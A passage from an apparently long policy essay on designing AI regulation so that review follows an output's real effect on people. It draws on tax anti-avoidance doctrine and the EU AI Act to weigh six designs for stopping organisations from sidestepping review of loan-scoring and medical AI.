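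Departments must also publish their assessments, which makes it possible to look for gaps. By 2024, a research team led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario had identified about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, while the official website held fewer than 30 assessments. The difference is large, but it doesn't show how many uses violated the directive, because some supported research or office work and involved no decisions about individuals, and others predated the directive's requirements or had already ended.

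As with New York's missing audits, a missing assessment doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. But because Canada's definition is broader, a department can't excuse leaving out a loan-scoring tool by saying that officers gave the score little weight.

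## Ways to make review follow the effect of an output

A law more ambitious than Canada's directive would give an AI judgment the same review whenever it has the same effect on people, whatever its form. The argument for equal treatment runs as follows:

1. Review exists to prevent certain harms, such as wrongful refusals and missed diagnoses.
2. Whether an AI judgment causes such a harm depends on its effect, meaning what happens to the person because of it.
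3. An organisation can change the form of a judgment without changing its effect.
4. Review should therefore follow the effect.

Most review is meant to prevent harm, but different laws address different harms. If a credit bureau's file on the loan applicant contains someone else's debt, the bureau may have breached its duty of accuracy even if she gets the loan. A medical device regulator would have no reason to examine that file. So two outputs with equal effects need equal review only if the laws that cover them have the same purpose. A diagnostic algorithm meets this condition when a company offers it both as a device and as a laboratory service, because patients need protection from wrong results either way.

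Human checks complicate the claim that harm depends on effect. Suppose the lender's software wrongly recommends refusing 40 good applicants a year. If officers catch 30 of the errors, the software does far less harm than it would by refusing people automatically, and lighter review is reasonable. If they catch two, it does almost as much harm. Goldenfein reads the empirical research as consistently showing that human oversight does not improve a system's performance, but also criticises researchers for generalising from artificial experiments. The Allegheny hotline workers, who caught many understated scores, are a counterexample. An organisation has a good claim to lighter review if it can show that its staff catch errors, but not if it can show only that they were present.

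Requiring a confirmation click changes the effect of an output very little if 297 of 300 refusals stay in place. A change of form can matter, though, as when Kentucky added a recommendation to its bail scores and made judges more lenient. This exception only slightly weakens the case for basing review on effect, because a change of form that alters the effect should also alter the review.

The argument also depends on somebody being able to find out the effect in time. When a maker starts selling a loan model, it knows whether the screen will show "recommend decline", but not whether officers at 40 different banks will follow the recommendation. A duty to test before use has to be based on something visible by then, usually the form or the stated purpose. The argument therefore supports effect as the aim of review, but not necessarily as the trigger. Form can be a sensible approximation of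 effect if the law can correct it when the two differ.

### Rules, standards and tax avoidance

Legal scholars know this problem as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because drivers know in advance what it forbids, while a ban on driving too fast is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was too fast. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice as mainly about whether officials work out the law's content before or after people act. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they suit common conduct. Standards suit conduct that is too rare or varied to justify writing a rule in advance.

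Suppose a rule on AI in lending costs $2m to write and $200 to apply to each system, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $2,000 to apply. The rule costs $1.8m more upfront and saves $1,800 per system, so it is cheaper once it covers more than 1,000 systems. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because it costs them less to find out what it requires. A rule will still cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate choice, so the remedy for a crude rule may be a more detailed rule.

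Tax law uses detailed rules for ordinary transactions and a general standard for arrangements that people design to get around those rules. In the United States the standard is the economic substance doctrine. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that courts can use such doctrines to deny tax benefits even if a transaction satisfies the literal requirements of the law. Preng, Webber and Vasquez, in *Economic substance has drawn renewed IRS attention*, trace the doctrine to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a case about a woman who created a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days to reduce her tax.

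Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than tax. Under a similar test for AI, a regulator could disregard the lender's confirmation click unless the click had changed a meaningful number of refusals and the lender had a substantial reason for it besides escaping review.

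*Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (Tax Controversy 360, 2025) reports that the US Tax Court decides separately whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction before applying the two-part test. A similar step for AI would protect exemptions that lawmakers wanted people to use. For example, a company whose AI ranks drugs for doctors and shows them the supporting studies may avoid device review. Congress intended that result, so the company's motives shouldn't matter.

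Britain's general anti-abuse rule applies to an arrangement if a tax advantage was a main purpose of it and nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. According to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, three members of an independent panel give a reasoned opinion on each case that the tax authority, HMRC, refers to them, normally within 60 days of receiving the material. HMRC publishes the opinions. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns a scheme for disguising pay and is meant to help people recognise abusive arrangements.

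General anti-avoidance rules seem to reduce tax avoidance. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, found that companies avoided less tax after countries adopted or strengthened such rules. The drop was largest among companies that had previously avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, found that avoidance also fell among 517 Chinese companies after China introduced a general rule in 2008. But China also cut its main corporate tax rate that year, which makes a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret.

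Courts can weaken or remove such rules. Poland enacted one in 2003, and its constitutional court struck it down the next year, according to an earlier draft by Cowx and Kerr (2020), *The general anti-avoidance rule*. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, describes American judges who increasingly reject or limit anti-abuse doctrines because they worry that these doctrines stop taxpayers from relying on the law as written. A regulator seeking a similar power over AI would be wise to get it from the legislature, especially after a court held that the FDA had no statutory authority for its rule on laboratory tests.

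The tax evidence may not carry over fully to AI. Companies report their profits and taxes every year, so a tax authority can estimate how much tax a scheme saved, but lenders don't routinely report how many people they refused because of an AI estimate.

### Six designs

An anti-avoidance standard is best kept for contrived cases. For everyday cases, rule-makers can tie the rules themselves more closely to an output's effect in at least six ways.

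#### Triggers based on function

A functional trigger requires review based on what software does for its users, regardless of what its maker calls it. For example, a credit law could cover any software that estimates how likely a person is to repay, if a lender uses the estimate to decide on loans. Europe's Rule 11 for medical software comes close to being a functional trigger. Such triggers stop makers from avoiding review by relabelling their products, because a scribe that summarises appointments does the same thing when it is called a note formatter.

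The AI Act only partly follows this approach. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose the provider specifies, though marketing also counts. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for a high-risk purpose. Regulators can therefore demand testing before the system harms anyone.

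When a product's function triggers review, its maker can respond by stopping just short of that function. Instead of one estimate of default risk, it could sell a bank ten sub-scores, for income stability, past arrears and so on, and leave the bank to add them up in a spreadsheet. Functional triggers also catch harmless products, because a formula with three inputs may perform the same function as a complicated model. Makers of simple tools bear much of that burden, and some may stop selling them.

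#### Joint assessment of connected components

Joint assessment treats the ten sub-scores and the spreadsheet as one system. The EU's draft guidelines take this approach and, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, extend it to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a limited exception for genuinely separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Sellers will probably describe their modules in those terms to qualify for it.

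Testing components separately can miss a danger even when nobody is trying to avoid review. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward. The supplier of the risk system updates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives different estimates from those its maker tested it with, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

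The lender could run a fairly simple joint test. A tester feeds in bank statements for 100 invented applicants, 20 of whom have a second income, and checks whether the final estimates reflect that income. If the AI summary omits it, the estimates will be wrong, and the tester can trace the error back to the summary.

Deciding who should pay for the test is harder. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* concludes that responsibility sits across the full system, but this doesn't settle how four suppliers should split the cost. The organisation that connects the components is the obvious candidate, because it can see the whole chain. But a small hospital may lack the skills, and if its four suppliers each release an update every month, it could face 48 retests a year. Organisations could also try to avoid joint assessment by having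 an employee copy scores from one system into another, so that the two appear unconnected.

#### A presumption with published reasons

Under a rebuttable presumption, the law lists important uses, such as deciding on loans, and requires full review of AI in those uses by default. An organisation can argue that its system has too little influence to need full review, but it must publish its reasons. This stops organisations from quietly deciding that a law does not apply to them, as New York's employers could. The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks partly works this way, since providers must document their own assessment and register the system.

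The presumption should depend on a fact that is easy to check, such as whether a loan officer can see the output before deciding. The US federal presumption instead depends on an official's judgment of how much the AI influences the decision.

The obvious way for a lender to get around a presumption is to publish a standard statement that its officers "consider all relevant information", which almost any lender could say. Three figures would be more informative: how many applicants the software recommended refusing, how many of those officers refused, and what share of a random sample officers refuse without seeing the software's output. The lender would bear most of the cost of collecting these figures. Cowx and Kerr's finding about the burden of proof gives this design some indirect support.

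American tax law also rewards early disclosure. The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose it. Tax Controversy 360 reports that the lower rate applies only if the disclosure comes with the tax return. A lender could likewise pay a smaller penalty for getting its reasons wrong if it published them before using a model than if it produced them after an investigation began.

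#### Duties that rise in steps

Graduated duties reduce what a maker gains by crossing any one line. In the earlier invented example, changing a product's form saved $1.9m on review and left the maker $1.2m better off after reshaping costs and the expected penalty. If the law spread that $1.9m difference over four equal steps, moving down one step would save $475,000. With reshaping still costing $200,000, the maker would gain only $150,000, even if the expected penalty fell to a quarter, or $125,000.

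Canada's four impact levels and Europe's medical device classes both work roughly this way. Low-risk tools benefit most, because their makers can meet a few basic duties instead of having to choose between meeting all of them or none.

Steps do not help if a single easy change moves a product down several of them. They also give organisations a reason to slant their answers to the questionnaire that assigns the level. A lender asked how easily it could reverse the effects of a refusal might answer that the applicant can always apply again. The regulator has more work too, because it has to define each extra boundary between steps and settle disputes near it.

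#### Labels for source and uncertainty

A label that stays with an output lets later readers see where it came from and judge how far to trust it. For the loan estimate, it might read: "Default risk 12%, plausible range 9% to 16%. Model version 4, 3 March 2026. No human check. Do not use after September 2026." A later officer can see from the range that the applicant's true risk could be on either side of the lender's 10% cut-off, which would not be clear from the 12% alone.

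Labels are most useful for records, where readers can otherwise mistake a judgment for a fact. Manitoba's guidance on AI scribes includes a simple label. The AI Act now also requires some makers to disclose their system's known limitations and failure modes to a company that takes over responsibility for it, but this information need not reach the officer who reads a file.

Makers can produce labels with little effort. The owners of record systems have more work to do, because they have to keep the label attached when staff copy a number into an email or another database. A maker might also use labels to shift blame. If every screen warns that the estimate must not be the sole basis for a decision, the maker can say that officers ignored the warning. Readers may well ignore it, since even visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased recommendations in the experiment that *AI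 Consilium* describes.

#### Reclassification when use changes

An organisation can classify a system correctly and later use it for something else. Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this by moving the maker's duties to whoever makes the change. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The same applies to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on one.

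The original maker is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, the Act has specified that this cooperation includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, where relevant.

These rules stop anyone from buying a product for a lightly regulated purpose and then using it for a heavily regulated one without further review. A lender that bought a loss forecast and then started ranking applicants with it would have to get it assessed as a high-risk system.

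The maker has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A maker could put that sentence in every contract to avoid the duty, which would leave the lender with all the duties and perhaps without the information it needs to meet them. Schnurr notes that the Act's separate duties for suppliers of components contain no such exception, so it is unclear how much the sentence would protect the maker.

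Gradual changes are harder to catch than deliberate ones. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general AI assistant. Recruiters use it to summarise CVs, and some start using it to compare candidates. Nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system, and it is unclear when, if ever, the company became the provider of one. If the threshold for becoming a provider were low, many ordinary employers would take on duties meant for software makers. The assistant's maker may not hear of the change, because the Act does not seem to require anyone to tell it.

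EU guidance on general-purpose AI models uses a numerical threshold instead. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a cut-off under which a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold gives companies more certainty, but it measures how much computing they used, not how their system affects people. A company could turn an existing chatbot into a CV-ranking tool with a template of written instructions and almost no computing.

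Regulators could also reclassify outputs by measuring how much people rely on them. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score's legal status already depends on how strongly banks draw on it. A regulator could measure this routinely by having lenders decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score. If seeing the score raised refusals by 20 percentage points, for example, it would become subject to the duties for decisions instead of those for advice.

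A lender could keep that figure low by measuring it only in its most independent branch. It might also prefer not to measure reliance at all, so the law would have to treat missing figures as a sign of heavy reliance. Even figures measured honestly could be too low if officers have already learned from the model.

Frequent reclassification would be expensive, mostly for the organisations that use AI. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a cheaper routine for medical AI whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause significant harm. Makers would rerun the tests from the original FDA review, less and less often if the product stays stable. Hospitals would also pool anonymised results for some devices. Rerunning old tests can show that the software has changed, but not that it is being used on different patients or for different purposes, so the pooled results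 matter more for reclassification. The institute cites a 2021 study in which a model for predicting sepsis performed substantially worse in hospitals than its developer had reported.

How well Article 25 works is still unknown, because the EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### The designs applied to a loan

| Design | What it means for the lender | Avoidance it stops | Avoidance it invites | Who pays most |
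|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional trigger | The 12% estimate needs review even if the maker calls it an "insight" | Relabelling | Selling sub-scores for the bank to add up | Makers, including those of simple tools |
| Joint assessment | A tester checks the AI summary and the estimate together | Splitting a system into modules | Having staff copy results between systems | The lender, if it connects the parts |
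| Presumption with reasons | The lender publishes figures if it claims that officers decide independently | Quiet self-exemption | Standard wording | The lender |
| Duties in steps | An estimate needs accuracy tests, a recommendation adds notice, and an automatic refusal adds appeal | Small changes that remove every duty | Optimistic answers about the level | The regulator and firms near a line |
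| Labels | The file shows the estimate's source, date and range | Passing off a judgment as a fact | Warnings that shift blame | Owners of record systems |
| Reclassification | Duties increase if officers start following the estimate closely | Changing the use after a light review | Not measuring, or measuring in an untypical branch | The lender |

The designs partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Joint assessment catches the sub-scores that a functional trigger misses, and published figures make it harder for a lender to understate its level. But a lender that had to comply with all six might spend more on review than it could lose on bad loans.

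### Paperwork, delay and overstretched reviewers

A wider trigger for review can make people less safe. Suppose a regulator can carefully review 150 systems a year, spending 100 hours on each. A narrow law requires review of 150 systems, 90 of which are dangerous. The law misses another 60 dangerous systems, so the legislature widens it to cover 3,000 systems, including all 150 dangerous ones. If the reviewers now choose 150 systems at random, they will on average reach only seven or eight of the dangerous ones. If they divide their time equally, each system gets five hours.

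The FDA already faces a version of this problem. Paragon Health Institute reports that the agency has acknowledged it lacks the resources to significantly expand its monitoring of products on the market. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, has said that the FDA cannot by itself oversee AI after release. US agencies also left out some required information for most of the high-impact systems they were operating, even though OMB's definition of "high-impact" is narrow. Tripling the number of entries would probably not make the agencies more careful.

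Review can lead to deaths by delaying useful tools. If a diagnostic tool would prevent 50 deaths a year, a six-month review would allow about 25 of those deaths, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that. Compliance costs are also harder for small organisations to afford. Paragon warns that unnecessary costs would increase the advantage that well-funded health systems have over smaller ones in buying AI.

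Reviewing outputs by their effect also creates uncertainty about which rules apply. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on the taxation of derivatives, accepts that clear regulatory lines almost always invite new tax planning, but argues that this is better than leaving legitimate planners unsure of the law. A lender that cannot tell which duties will apply might abandon a model that treats applicants more fairly than its loan officers do. Schnurr similarly warns that companies may stop improving their systems if too many updates trigger a new assessment. This concern is reasonable, although Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or advised the project behind Schnurr's paper.

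As a compromise, Schnurr suggests that routine updates should need no new assessment, but that the provider should periodically check whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one. These checks would add some paperwork.

The objections are strongest against giving every covered system a full review, which might take several months. Asking organisations for a short public entry on which systems they use, and what happens to the people those systems evaluate, is much less open to these objections because it might take only a few hours.

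### A workable combination for a small regulator

A regulator with few staff could therefore require a little information from many organisations and investigate only some of them:

- The law lists a few important uses by function, such as deciding on loans, jobs, benefits and treatment. Every organisation that uses AI for one of them files a one-page public entry.
- Duties rise in four steps, according to how much harm an error could do and how hard it would be to reverse.
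- The law presumes that staff follow the output. An organisation that wants a lower step because they don't must publish figures to support its claim.
- Auditors concentrate on those claims, but also check some other entries at random and respond to complaints.
- A narrow anti-avoidance standard covers arrangements whose main purpose is to escape review and which barely change outcomes.

The regulator would assess connected components together only during audits. It could limit labels to judgments that an organisation sends elsewhere or keeps for more than a few months. Small lenders would have too few cases to measure reliance accurately, so those using the same software could pool their results.

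Suppose 2,000 organisations file entries and 200 of them claim a lower step. Each year, auditors examine 40 of the 200 claims, 20 random entries and 20 complaints. If each audit takes 60 hours, the total is 4,800 hours, or the annual casework of just over three reviewers. A false claim has a 20% chance of being audited. If audits expose half of the false claims they examine, the chance of a penalty is 10%.

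Whether that is enough to deter avoidance depends largely on the size of the steps. In the earlier invented example, a false claim that removed all the heavy duties would save $1.9m for $200,000 in reshaping costs, so the penalty would have to exceed $17m to make avoidance unprofitable. If the claim saved only the $475,000 from moving down one step, a penalty above $2.75m would be enough. A small regulator would find the lower figure much easier to defend in court, and it could reduce the penalty further for organisations that disclosed doubtful arrangements at the start.

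The anti-avoidance standard would need little staff time if the regulator used it only for unusual cases. A panel of three outside experts could give opinions, as the British tax panel does, and publishing those opinions would warn other organisations about similar arrangements. The regulator would also have to show that lawmakers did not intend to allow the lighter route, so the panel would have no reason to find against a hospital that gave its doctors more time and better information.

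This combination would still miss organisations that never file an entry, and complaints would rarely expose them. The regulator could ask software makers for their customer lists and compare these with the entries, but that would not find a lender that had built its own model.
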